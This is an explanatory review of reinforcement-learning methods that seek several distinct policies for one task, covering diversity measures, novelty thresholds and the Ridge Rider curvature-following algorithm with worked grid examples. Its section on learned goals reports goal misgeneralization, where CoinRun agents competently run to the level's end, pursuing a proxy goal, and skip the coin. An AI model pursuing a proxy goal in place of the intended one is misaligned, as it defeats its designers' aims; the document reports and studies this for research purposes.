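# Finding multiple distinct policies for one reinforcement learning task

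## Why one task can have many solutions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, that scores what happened. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward. Engineers use the method to control robots, play games such as Go and, more recently, train language models. A training run normally ends with one solution, although most tasks have several. For example, a simulated humanoid rewarded for moving forward can walk, hop or drag itself along (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*). A growing group of methods deliberately looks for these alternatives.

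### States, actions, rewards and policies

A simple example is a five-by-five grid in which an agent must get from the top left corner to the bottom right. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses this grid to show how much equally good routes can differ.

A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, here the cell the agent is in. The actions are the moves up, down, left and right. The reward is 1 for the move that reaches the goal and 0 for every other move. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives a probability to each action $a$ in each state $s$. In practice the policy is usually a neural network with adjustable numbers called parameters, written $\theta$. An episode is one attempt at the task, and a trajectory, written $\tau$, is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in that episode.

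The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a free course on reinforcement learning, gives two reasons for the discount factor $\gamma$: a reward now is worth more than the same reward later, and without discounting, an infinite sum of rewards might not be finite. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that reaches the far corner in eight moves has a return of $0.9^7$, about 0.48. A two-move detour lowers it to about 0.39. Because policies and environments can both be random, the standard aim is to maximise the average return over the trajectories a policy produces, written $J(\pi)$.

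A shortest route across the grid takes four moves right and four moves down, in any order. There are 70 such routes, and they all have the same return. The reward therefore gives no reason to prefer any one of them, whether it runs along the top edge, down the left edge, or in a staircase through the middle.

The point can be made general using a policy's state occupancy, which is the probability distribution of how often it visits each state. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as a relative frequency of visits, discounted by how far in the future they lie. Without the discount, a policy that follows the top and right edges spends one eighth of its moves in each of eight cells and never enters the other cells on its way to the goal. A policy that follows the left and bottom edges shares only the starting cell with it. If the occupancy also counts which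 action the policy takes in each state, it describes behaviour completely, because policies and occupancies correspond one to one under standard assumptions, as *AutoQD* (2025) points out. The average return is a weighted sum of the reward for each state and action times how often the policy visits that pair, so a great many occupancies can give the same return.

### Why training returns only one of them

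Most of the methods discussed below build on policy-gradient training, which treats $J$ as a height and moves the parameters uphill in small steps:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta), \qquad \nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)\Big].$$

The first expression is the step, with $\alpha$ as its size. The second, which OpenAI derives in a later chapter of the course, shows how to estimate the uphill direction from experience. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the update then raises the probability of each action it took in proportion to the return of the episode. (A refinement counts only the rewards that came after the action, since an action cannot affect earlier ones.)

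On the grid, an episode that never reaches the goal has a return of zero and contributes nothing to this estimate. Updates from the first episodes that reach the goal make the moves in those episodes more likely. The agent then takes those moves more often, which reinforces them further. A route's small early lead can grow this way until the policy follows that route almost every time, though 69 others would have done equally well.

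Training again with another random seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters and the chance events of a run, may not produce a different solution. It would probably work on a symmetrical grid, but in most tasks some solutions are much easier to reach than others. Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2020) argue in *Goodhart's law, diversity and a series of seemingly unrelated toy problems* that if one of two equally good solutions is easier to find, gradient training will probably find only that one. Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues (2020) give a geometric reason in the companion paper, *Ridge Rider*. They treat training as moving downhill on a loss, a quantity to minimise. They show that runs started near a saddle, a point where the ground is level but falls away in several directions, do not scatter, because gradient descent always bends towards the direction in which the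 ground curves down most sharply.

In *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022) put an agent at the centre of a plane with four landmarks and rewarded it for reaching any of them. In the hardest version, the landmarks were 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 times the normal size and gave 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 times the normal reward, respectively. Seven restarts of a standard policy-gradient algorithm never produced the best policy, which heads for the smallest landmark. An agent that moves at random tends to reach large landmarks first, and training then reinforces going to them.

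In the stag hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and catching a hare alone. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) studies a version in which two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get 1 each. If only one player hunts the stag, that player gets $c$, a heavy loss, and the other gets 3. Both "stag, stag" and "hare, hare" are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by switching alone. If $c = -100$, hunting the stag is the better choice only when the partner does so with probability above 101/102, about 99 per cent. If both players start below that threshold, both gradients point towards the hare and continue to do so. With starting probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance of ever reaching the better equilibrium is therefore at most $1 - (101/102)^2$,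 about 2 per cent. At $c = -5$ the bound is still only 27 per cent. In the paper's experiments, which used ten seeds at each of four values of $c$, the algorithm rarely reached the stag equilibrium. Random restarts would eventually work, but the number needed grows with the size of the possible loss.

In much of deep learning, it matters little which solution training finds, because most solutions score about equally well and behave similarly. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is not true of reinforcement learning, where two local optima (policies that no small change would improve) can be entirely different strategies. A strategy is a recognisable way of reaching an outcome, such as taking the upper or the lower route.

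### The general problem

To search for several solutions one has to state what counts as several. Zhou and colleagues give a formulation that covers most of the field. Choose a number $M$ of policies, a diversity measure $D$ that says how different two policies are, and a novelty threshold $\delta$, the smallest difference at which two policies count as distinct. Then solve

$$\max_{\pi_k} J(\pi_k) \ \text{ for every } 1 \le k \le M, \qquad \text{subject to } D(\pi_i, \pi_j) \ge \delta \ \text{ for every pair } i < j.$$

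The choice of $\delta$ strongly affects how many policies count as distinct. Suppose that on the grid $D$ counts the cells that one route visits and the other misses. With $\delta = 1$, all 70 shortest routes count as distinct, including pairs that differ by a single cell and that most people would call the same. With $\delta = 7$, two shortest routes can share only the start and the goal. Since the starting cell has just two neighbours, at most two shortest routes can do this, and a third policy would have to take a longer route and get a lower return. A policy limited by the constraint in this way need not be a local optimum, because it might get a higher return if it could move closer to one of the others.

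The problem is also hard to solve directly. The number of pairs is $M(M-1)/2$, so ten policies bring 45 constraints, all of them shifting as training goes on. Each family of methods changes or relaxes something:

- Iterative methods, such as the reward-switching algorithm of Zhou and colleagues, train one policy at a time and compare it only with those already found.
- Population methods train all the policies together and often replace the threshold with a bonus. Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the sum of the returns plus a weighted score for how spread out the whole set is.
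- Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, turn the problem round: they maximise diversity and make return the constraint, so that every policy must reach a stated share of the best return.
- Tang and colleagues have no diversity constraint. They train on randomly altered rewards and then check how the resulting policies do in the original game.
- Ridge Rider uses neither $D$ nor $\delta$. It sends separate copies of the policy along different directions of downward curvature and relies on these to lead to different solutions.

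With the older approach of quality-diversity optimisation, the user chooses a behaviour descriptor, a short vector that summarises how a policy behaves. The algorithm typically keeps the best policy for each region of descriptor values.

### Reasons for wanting several policies

Researchers build these methods for different reasons, most commonly robustness. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar et al., 2020) compares an agent that has memorised the shortest path through a forest with a person who remembers several paths, including slower ones. If a tree falls across the shortest path, the agent fails and the person takes another. The paper's robustness analysis covers only changed tasks whose best policy earns a near-optimal return in the original task and behaves the same way in both. This includes a blocked path but excludes changes that require behaviour that would not have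 been rewarded before.

A second motive is exploration, where the extra policies are only a means to finding one better policy. An agent learns from the data it collects, so a population that behaves in varied ways gathers more varied data, and its best member may end up better than an agent trained alone. *Effective Diversity*, by Parker-Holder and colleagues, is mainly concerned with this use.

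In games with several players, the set of solutions matters in itself. Different equilibria can give players very different rewards, as in the stag hunt. Tang and colleagues add that a player who knows the equilibria can work out which one a stranger is playing and respond to it.

Two policies with the same return may also differ in qualities that nobody can train for directly, such as how well they cope with disturbances or cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The *Ridge Rider* paper notes that direct optimisation is impossible by definition for some of these qualities, since a partner the agent has practised with is no longer unfamiliar. The remaining option is to produce several candidate policies and choose among them afterwards. Industry has also begun to take an interest in the general idea. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), a case study in the automated testing of the ice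 hockey game NHL26, defines diversity by the state in which an agent ends up.

### The same reward, different goals

The last use of finding multiple policies is to list what a system might have learned. Training shapes a policy through the rewards it receives in the situations it encounters, called the training distribution. If two outcomes always occur together in those situations, the reward is the same whichever one the policy pursues.

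The standard illustration is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. "Go right" is a proxy goal, an outcome that coincides with the rewarded one in training but may not elsewhere.

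In CoinRun, a search for several policies might, with luck, return one that goes right and one that goes for the coin, which would show the designers that training did not distinguish between the two goals. But it might instead return ten policies that jump differently and all run past the coin.

The grid shows why neither result is guaranteed. Suppose the goal cell is green and stays in the bottom right corner throughout training. A policy that follows the top edge and one that follows the left edge share almost no cells, yet both may have learned to go to the corner, in which case both will ignore the green cell if it moves to the centre. Conversely, if two policies follow the same route in training, any measure computed from their training episodes gives a difference of zero, but one may head for the corner and the other for the green cell, wherever it is. It is therefore an open question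 whether different policies have different learned goals, where a learned goal is the outcome a trained policy competently brings about across situations, including ones outside training. The answer depends first on what $D$ measures and which situations it covers.

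## How to measure whether two policies differ

The diversity measure $D$ can compare the actions that two policies choose, the states they reach or a short summary of their behaviour, and these choices can rank the same policies in opposite orders. Fu and colleagues show this with three shortest routes across the five-by-five grid. Two of the routes are staircases that stay close to the diagonal and mirror each other, and the third runs along the edge. Most people would call the staircases similar and the edge route different from both. Six measures give these scores:

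| Measure | Staircase and staircase | Staircase and edge |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between actions | ∞ | ∞ |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence between trajectories | log 2 | log 2 |
| Share of visited states where the actions differ | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Distance between the actions over the whole grid | √7 | 1 |
| Distance between positions, step by step | 2√2 ≈ 2.8 | 2√6 ≈ 4.9 |
| Earth mover's distance between positions | 5.7 | 11.3 |

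The first four measures depend on actions, and each either gives the two pairs the same score or ranks them in the wrong order. The last two depend on positions and match the human judgement.

### Comparing actions

The most direct comparison puts both policies in the same state and checks how far their action probabilities differ. With states $s$ drawn from some distribution $q$, a common version is

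$$D(\pi_i, \pi_j) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\Big[\sum_a \pi_i(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_i(a \mid s)}{\pi_j(a \mid s)}\Big].$$

The sum inside the brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two policies agree, and infinite if the first takes an action that has probability zero under the second. On the grid, one staircase leaves the starting cell in a different direction from the other two routes, so the KL divergence between it and each of them is infinite.

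The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinities by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, $m = (p + p')/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, p') = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p' \,\|\, m).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. But when it is computed over whole trajectories, it equals log 2 for any two policies that each follow a single fixed route, even if their routes differ by only one move.

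Counting disagreements state by state gives finer scores but ranks the pairs in the wrong order. The two staircases meet at four cells before the goal and choose opposite moves in each, so they disagree on 8 of the 16 state visits along the two routes. The staircase and the edge route disagree only at the start, so they score 2 out of 16. The edge route never enters most of the staircase's cells, so its policy could prescribe any action there without changing the route. Fu and colleagues assume that the actions match, but this choice is arbitrary, and a different one would change the score.

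Action measures take little compute because they need only the two policies' action probabilities on a shared list of states. Parker-Holder and colleagues use a determinant to turn similar lists into a score for a whole population. Action measures overstate the difference between policies when different actions have the same effect. In Zhou and colleagues' example from the strategy game StarCraft II, a unit that attacks and then moves looks the same to a viewer as one that moves and then attacks, yet their action probabilities are very different at each step. A footballer who stands idle far from the ball can inflate the measured difference in the same way.

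### The likelihood of a trajectory

Zhou and colleagues let the new policy $\pi_i$ play and measure how improbable its actions would be under a reference policy $\pi_j$, meaning one that the search has already found:

$$D(\pi_i, \pi_j) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_i}\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi_j(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Computing the cross-entropy between a new policy $\pi_i$ and an old one requires episodes from the new policy and the old policy's action probabilities, so the two are compared in the states the new policy visits. Cross-entropy was chosen over KL divergence because the KL divergence along a trajectory equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of $\pi_i$, which measures how random the new policy's choices are. An algorithm that maximises KL can therefore raise its score just by making the new policy less random, which reduces exploration.

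Suppose the reference policy goes left or right with equal probability in some state. A new policy that does the same has a KL divergence of zero from the reference, and one that always goes left has a KL divergence of log 2. The cross-entropy is log 2 in both cases, so it doesn't reward the second policy just for being deterministic. But cross-entropy can still favour deterministic policies. If the reference goes right 80 per cent of the time, always going left gives the highest cross-entropy.

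In the same example, cross-entropy gives two identical coin-flippers a score of log 2 at every step, although the difference between identical policies should be zero. A score therefore means little unless we know how random the reference policy is.

### Comparing the states that policies visit

Occupancy measures ignore actions and compare how often each policy visits each state. If $q_i$ and $q_j$ are the two state occupancies, a simple version is the total variation distance,

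$$D(\pi_i, \pi_j) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_s |q_i(s) - q_j(s)|,$$

which runs from 0 for identical occupancies to 1 for occupancies with no state in common. Nobody knows the occupancies exactly in a large environment, so estimating them takes episodes from both policies.

The total variation distance is 1 whenever two policies visit disjoint sets of states, no matter how close those states are. For example, one route might follow the top and right edges of the grid. A second drops down a row at the start and then runs parallel to the first, one cell further in. A third follows the left and bottom edges. Leaving aside the start and the goal, neither the second nor the third route shares a cell with the first, so both are at distance 1 from it. The formula compares probabilities only at the same state and ignores how far apart different states are.

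Training a classifier to guess which policy produced a given state leads to the same problem. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) gives the ideal classifier when all policies are equally likely. The probability that policy $z$ produced state $s$ is its occupancy $q_z(s)$ divided by the sum of all the policies' occupancies at $s$. For two policies, the average information a state gives about which policy produced it equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their occupancies. Once the policies have no states in common, the classifier is always right and the score can't rise any further.

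The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) softens this all-or-nothing comparison by means of a kernel $k(x, y)$, a function that gives the similarity of two samples. Drawing $x$ and $x'$ from one policy and $y$ and $y'$ from the other,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)].$$

The discrepancy is large if samples from the same policy resemble each other and samples from different policies do not. *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient* (Masood and Doshi-Velez, 2019) uses whole trajectories as the samples. To compare two trajectories, it stacks the states and actions of each into one vector, cuts both vectors to the length of the shorter trajectory, and applies a function $g$ that keeps the states, the actions or both. The kernel is Gaussian, $k(x, y) = \exp(-\|x - y\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$. For hospital data, where new policies can't be tried on patients,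 it instead compares the probabilities that two policies give to recorded treatment histories.

The width $\sigma$ sets how close two samples must be to count as similar. If the samples are positions on the grid and $\sigma = 1$, two neighbouring cells have a similarity of 0.61 and two cells four steps apart have 0.0003. With $\sigma = 0.2$, neighbours have a similarity of 0.000004, so MMD behaves much like total variation. Stacking by time step also creates false differences, because two robots that walk with the same gait but half a stride out of phase differ at every step. The first term of the formula grows when a policy's own episodes resemble one another, so maximising MMD, like maximising KL, favours less random policies.

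### Measuring how far apart the states are

Fu and colleagues argue that a measure should include the distance between states explicitly. Their general form is

$$D(\pi_i, \pi_j) = \mathbb{E}_{(s, s') \sim \Gamma}\big[g(d(s, s'))\big],$$

where $d$ is a distance between two states, $g$ here is a function that rescales it, and $\Gamma$ is a rule for pairing the states of one policy with those of the other. The earth mover's distance, also known as the Wasserstein distance, uses the cheapest possible pairing. It treats one occupancy as heaps of earth and asks how much work it takes to move them into the shape of the other.

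On the grid, each route has seven cells between the start and the goal. The two staircases share three of these cells, which add nothing to the distance. Each of the other four is one diagonal step, or $\sqrt{2}$, from its matching cell on the other staircase, so the total distance is $4\sqrt{2}$, about 5.7. The distance from a staircase to the edge route is twice as large. This measure also separates the pairs that total variation could not. The route along the top and right edges is 9.9 from its inner neighbour and 22.6 from the route on the opposite side.

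Training needs a version that scores individual states, so that the agent can receive the score as an extra reward. For a state $s$ in an episode of $H$ steps, the two versions that Fu and colleagues use are

$$r_{\text{kernel}}(s) = -\frac{1}{H}\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim q_j}\Big[e^{-\|s - s'\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}\Big], \qquad r_{\text{W}}(s) = \frac{1}{H}\big(f(s) - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim q_j}[f(s')]\big).$$

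In the Wasserstein version, $f$ is a neural network trained to give high values to the new policy's states and low values to the reference policy's. A limit on how steeply $f$ can change makes the score depend on how far apart the states are. The kernel version is half the last term of the MMD formula, applied to states. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD ignores the distance between states only when they are more than a few kernel widths apart, although Fu and colleagues class it among the measures that ignore state distance. Their own kernel version flattens out at the same point. In their tests, the Wasserstein version produced more varied humanoid gaits on average, while the kernel version did slightly better on two StarCraft maps.

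State distance can also miss differences between policies. Two agents that circle a track in opposite directions visit the same positions equally often, so if the state contains only position, every occupancy or state-distance measure gives zero. Fu and colleagues partly address this by joining the four most recent states into one vector, which reveals the direction of travel.

A distance also works only if the state contains the right features on sensible scales. If a position in metres and an angle in degrees go into the same sum of squares, the larger numbers dominate. When Fu and colleagues added every player's action to the state vector in simulated football, the average number of distinct strategies among four policies fell from 3.3 to 2.3 in a counter-attack and from 2.7 to 1.0 at a corner kick. In a smaller drill, random noise in the input did not cause a similar drop for the Wasserstein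 version, probably because the network can learn to ignore features that do not separate the policies.

### Averages and hand-chosen descriptors

Comparing whole distributions is expensive, and many methods compare averages instead. Zahavy and colleagues choose a vector of features $\phi(s, a)$ and average it over the states a policy visits in the long run:

$$\psi^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q_\pi,\, a \sim \pi}[\phi(s, a)].$$

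These averages are the policy's successor features, $\psi^\pi$. If there is one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, $\psi^\pi$ is the state occupancy. With fewer features than states, $\psi^\pi$ is a compressed version of the state occupancy.

Zahavy and colleagues make a new policy different by rewarding it for a low correlation between its successor features and those of earlier policies. They try both the average correlation over all earlier policies and the correlation with whichever earlier policy is closest in each state. The drawback of averaging is that two earlier policies with opposite features cancel out. In a task where a simulated walker had to stand, using the closest policy produced more varied poses, such as standing on either leg or with the legs spread.

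Compressing states into features can hide the difference between two policies. Suppose the features are the agent's row and column on a 5×5 grid, and the agent must get from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. One route goes two cells right, down the whole middle column, then two cells right. Another goes two cells down, across the whole middle row, then two cells down. Apart from the start and goal, the routes share only the centre cell, but the average position on both is the centre of the grid, so their successor features are identical.

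A hand-chosen behaviour descriptor is usually a short list of such averages, and $D$ is the distance between two lists. In Hedayatian and colleagues' walking tasks, the descriptor is the fraction of time each foot touches the ground. This separates many gaits, but it can't distinguish a robot that hops on both feet from one that steps from foot to foot if both robots have each foot down half the time.

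If the designer knows what distinguishes the solutions, a descriptor can work very well. Zhou and colleagues tested a quality-diversity algorithm on a game called Escalation, in which two players earn points by repeatedly stepping on a moving light together. Every possible number of joint steps is a separate equilibrium. With that number as its descriptor, the algorithm found 10 equilibria, while their own method, which was not given the descriptor, found 7.7 on average. But in the hard version of the four-landmark task, the algorithm found only 1.2 of the four solutions, even though its descriptor was the nearest landmark. It often stored policies before their training had converged. For StarCraft, Zhou and colleagues could not write a suitable descriptor, because nobody knows beforehand which behaviours will emerge.

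### Learned descriptors, images and text

*Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2019) compares policies by the trajectories they produce. An embedding map $\Phi$, chosen separately from the distance, turns each trajectory into a point, such as its final state, its list of actions or its total reward. Each policy then gives a distribution over points, and $D$ is the Wasserstein distance between two such distributions. The algorithm learns functions that score how typical a trajectory is of one policy and not the other, and these scores can guide training.

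Only the scores are learned, however. Pacchiano and colleagues take the maps from simple existing heuristics, and the choice of map determines which differences between policies the distance can measure. If the map records only the final state, all 70 shortest routes across the grid have a distance of zero from each other, because they end in the same place. Pacchiano and colleagues also describe a version that compares two policies' actions on "probe" states the user chooses, which could include states outside training.

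Later work learns the summary too. AURORA, a method by Grillotti and Cully, trains a network to compress states and reconstruct them, and uses the compressed form of an episode's last state as the descriptor. *AutoQD* starts from the occupancy of states and actions instead. It passes each state–action pair through a large number $m$ of random cosine waves,

$$\phi(s, a) = \sqrt{2/m}\,\big[\cos(w_1 \cdot (s, a) + b_1), \dots, \cos(w_m \cdot (s, a) + b_m)\big],$$

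and averages the results over a policy's episodes, with less weight on later steps. The distance between two such averages approximates the MMD between the occupancies. The paper proves that the chance of a given error falls exponentially as the numbers of episodes and waves grow.

These vectors are too long to serve as descriptors, so *AutoQD* reduces them with principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which the policies vary most. Better policies get more weight, and the algorithm repeats the analysis as it finds new policies. The user no longer has to name the features, but still has to set the width $\sigma$ and accept the assumption that large variation is important. For example, differences in how a robot swings its arm could take up a dimension of the descriptor without changing how the robot walks.

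When observations are images, the distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of how much two policies differ, because a small camera shift changes nearly every pixel. Fu and colleagues instead gave their Wasserstein network the last four camera images of a humanoid and let it learn what to compare. They evaluated the policies by the distance between their joint torques, which the network had never received. This distance was 0.62, compared with 0.71 when the network had the exact state and 0.53 for the best competing method. The runs varied by about 0.25, so it is unclear whether using images reduced the distance.

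Text has no natural distance measure either. In October 2026, Hedayatian and colleagues described language models' solutions to mathematics problems by their share of Python code, their use of mathematical symbols and page formatting, and how often the models checked their work. The resulting models differed mostly in presentation, and the researchers call for descriptors learned from data or from people's preferences. Another option is to measure distances between text embeddings, but this would help only if the encoder placed different arguments further apart than different layouts of the same argument.

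### Setting the threshold

After choosing a measure, researchers must decide how large a difference makes a policy new. This is hard to judge from the raw numbers. With the Wasserstein version, Fu and colleagues used thresholds from 0.004 in a small football drill to 0.2 on a StarCraft map.

Zhou and colleagues scale the threshold by the distance from a random policy. For each reference policy $\pi_j$ they set

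$$\delta_j = \alpha \cdot D(\pi_{\text{random}}, \pi_j),$$

which corrects for the fact that cross-entropy depends on how random the reference is. Suppose a reference policy on the grid gives its preferred move a probability of 97 per cent and each of the other three moves 1 per cent. Over eight moves, a random policy departs from the preferred move six times on average, and its cross-entropy is about 27.7. With $\alpha = 1$, a new policy must also make six unlikely moves out of eight. With $\alpha = 0.5$, three are enough.

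Even with this scaling, choosing $\alpha$ takes judgement, and Zhou and colleagues used values from 0.3 to 1.1 in different tasks. Their algorithm trains for the task only on episodes that pass the threshold. If $\alpha$ is too low, every episode passes from the start and the new policy can end up like the old one. If it is too high, the algorithm rejects most early episodes and spends much of its time exploring. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting at 1 and adjusting until the share of accepted episodes falls at first and then rises smoothly to 100 per cent. In a humanoid task, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 2 increased the diversity score of the first two policies from 0.60 to 0.75.

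Fu and colleagues train two policies without any constraint, which usually come out similar, and set the threshold $\delta$ to 1.2 or 1.4 times the distance between them. A new policy must therefore differ somewhat more than two ordinary runs do. If the two runs happen to find different solutions, the threshold may be too high to admit other solutions that lie closer together.

The number of distinct policies depends on these choices. Under the earth mover's distance, the two staircases and the edge route count as three policies if $\delta = 5$, two if $\delta = 6$, and one if $\delta = 12$. Hedayatian and colleagues avoid a sharp cutoff by using the Vendi Score, which gives an effective number of behaviours that can be fractional, but someone still has to choose its similarity function. For football, Fu and colleagues count two policies as the same if the ball passes through the same players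 in the same order. Zhou and colleagues found no measure they trusted for StarCraft and counted strategies by watching recordings of the games, which leaves the viewer to decide how different two strategies must be.

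## Branching along curvature directions of the loss: Ridge Rider

Ridge Rider (Parker-Holder et al.) searches for distinct policies by following the curvature of the loss instead of measuring how much policies differ. In reinforcement learning, the loss is the negative of the average return, $L(\theta) = -J(\pi_\theta)$.

### Slope and curvature

The gradient $\nabla L$ is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. A point where all the slopes are zero is stationary. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. A small step usually changes the gradient in some other direction than the step itself. The exceptions are the eigenvectors $e_i$, along which the change lines up with the step:

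$$H e_i = \lambda_i e_i, \qquad \|e_i\| = 1.$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ gives the curvature of the loss in that direction. The loss curves upwards if the eigenvalue is positive, as on a valley floor, and downwards if it is negative, as on a hilltop. A saddle point is a stationary point with both positive and negative eigenvalues.

A loss with two parameters shows why this is useful:

$$L(x, y) = -2x^2 + x^4 - \tfrac{1}{2}y^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}y^4 + x^2y^2.$$

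At the origin, the gradient is zero and the Hessian's eigenvectors lie along the two axes, with eigenvalues −4 along $x$ and −1 along $y$. Both eigenvalues are negative, so the origin is a maximum. Adding a third parameter $z$ with a term $z^2$ would make it a saddle and change nothing else. The loss has two minima at $(\pm 1, 0)$, where it is −1, and two deeper minima at $(0, \pm\sqrt{8})$, where it is −2.

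Gradient descent from $(0.01, 0.01)$ finds one of the shallow minima. Near a stationary point, each step of size $\alpha$ multiplies the offset along $e_i$ by $1 - \alpha\lambda_i$. If $\alpha = 0.1$, this factor is 1.4 for $x$ and 1.1 for $y$, so after ten steps $x$ is about 0.28 and $y$ only 0.026. Once $x^2$ exceeds one half, the term $x^2y^2$ pushes $y$ back towards zero, and the run ends near $(1, 0)$. A run that starts at $y = 0.01$ reaches a deep minimum only if $x$ starts within about $10^{-8}$ of zero.

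Following the second eigenvector instead keeps $x$ at zero. After a small first step to $(0, \alpha)$, the downhill direction continues along the $y$-axis. The eigenvectors along this path are still the two axes, with eigenvalues $-4 + 2y^2$ for the $x$-axis and $-1 + 3y^2/8$ for the $y$-axis. These cross at $y \approx 1.36$, after which the $y$-axis has the more negative curvature. An algorithm that always followed the second most negative eigenvalue would switch to the $x$ direction here, so Ridge Rider tracks the eigenvector by direction rather than by rank. At $y \approx 1.63$ the curvature along the ridge turns positive, and ordinary gradient descent then continues to $(0, \sqrt{8})$.

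### The algorithm

Parker-Holder and colleagues call the starting point the maximally invariant saddle. A symmetry $\phi$ is a rearrangement of the parameters that leaves the loss unchanged, and the starting point is the flattest one that every symmetry leaves in place:

$$\theta^{\text{MIS}} = \arg\min_\theta \|\nabla L(\theta)\| \quad \text{subject to } \phi(\theta) = \theta \text{ for every symmetry } \phi.$$

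A policy that already favours one of several equivalent options would not meet this condition. When the policy is a table of action preferences, the search for this point minimises the size of the gradient minus a bonus for random behaviour. For a neural network classifier, starting with all weights near zero serves the same purpose.

From there the algorithm computes the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, or just the few most negative, and puts them in an archive. Each can lead in two opposite directions. The algorithm takes one from the archive and moves along it:

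$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha e_i.$$

The Hessian is different at the new point, so the algorithm recomputes the eigenvectors and continues along the one that has the largest inner product with the previous eigenvector. The resulting path is the ridge. The user decides when to stop following it, usually when the loss stops falling, the curvature is no longer negative, or no new eigenvector has a large enough inner product with the previous one.

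The algorithm branches again where the ride ends and adds the new ridges to the archive. It can explore all the first-level branches before any second-level ones (breadth-first search) or follow a single path to its end before going back (depth-first search). Once no negative curvature is left, gradient descent can complete the optimization. The algorithm records each solution's fingerprint, the list of ridge numbers chosen at successive branching points. If ridges are numbered from zero, the deep minima in the example have the fingerprint [1] and are distinguished by the plus or minus direction.

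Theorem 1 in the *Ridge Rider* paper gives sufficient conditions for moving along an eigenvector, or ridge, to lower the loss. The gradient must point partly along the ridge, and the step size $\alpha$ must be small. The maximum step size depends on how closely the gradient lines up with the ridge, on the gap between the ridge's eigenvalue and its neighbours, and on how fast the Hessian changes. Under these conditions, two steps lower the loss by at least $\gamma\alpha\|\nabla L\|$, where $\gamma$ is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the ridge. In the simpler case of a ride that starts at a saddle and takes small steps, the loss keeps falling as long as the ridge's eigenvalue stays negative and its direction stays less than 90 degrees from every earlier direction.

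In the worked example, the first guarantee stops applying at $y \approx 1.36$, where the eigenvalues become equal, but the ride continues past this point without a problem. Neither result implies that two ridges end in different places.

For a network with a million parameters the Hessian has a trillion entries, far too many to compute and store. The approximate version therefore uses only products of the Hessian with a vector, which software for training networks can compute without the matrix itself:

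$$Hv = \nabla_\theta\big((\nabla_\theta L) \cdot v\big).$$

It finds the most negative eigenvalues by repeated multiplication (the power method or the related Lanczos method). After each step it corrects the old pair $(e, \lambda)$ by gradient descent on

$$\left\| \frac{1}{\lambda} H \frac{e}{\|e\|} - \frac{e}{\|e\|} \right\|^2,$$

which is zero exactly when $e$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$. A second theorem shows that this correction converges exponentially fast after a small move, and faster the further apart the eigenvalues lie.

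### Why symmetry repeats eigenvalues

In the lever game, two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Parker-Holder and colleagues used a version in which seven levers give 1, two give 0.8 and one gives 0.6. An agent that trains with a copy of itself settles on one of the seven best levers. If it is then paired with a stranger that trained the same way, the two match one time in seven, for an average reward of about 0.14. The 0.6 lever is the best choice with a stranger because it is the only lever with a unique reward.

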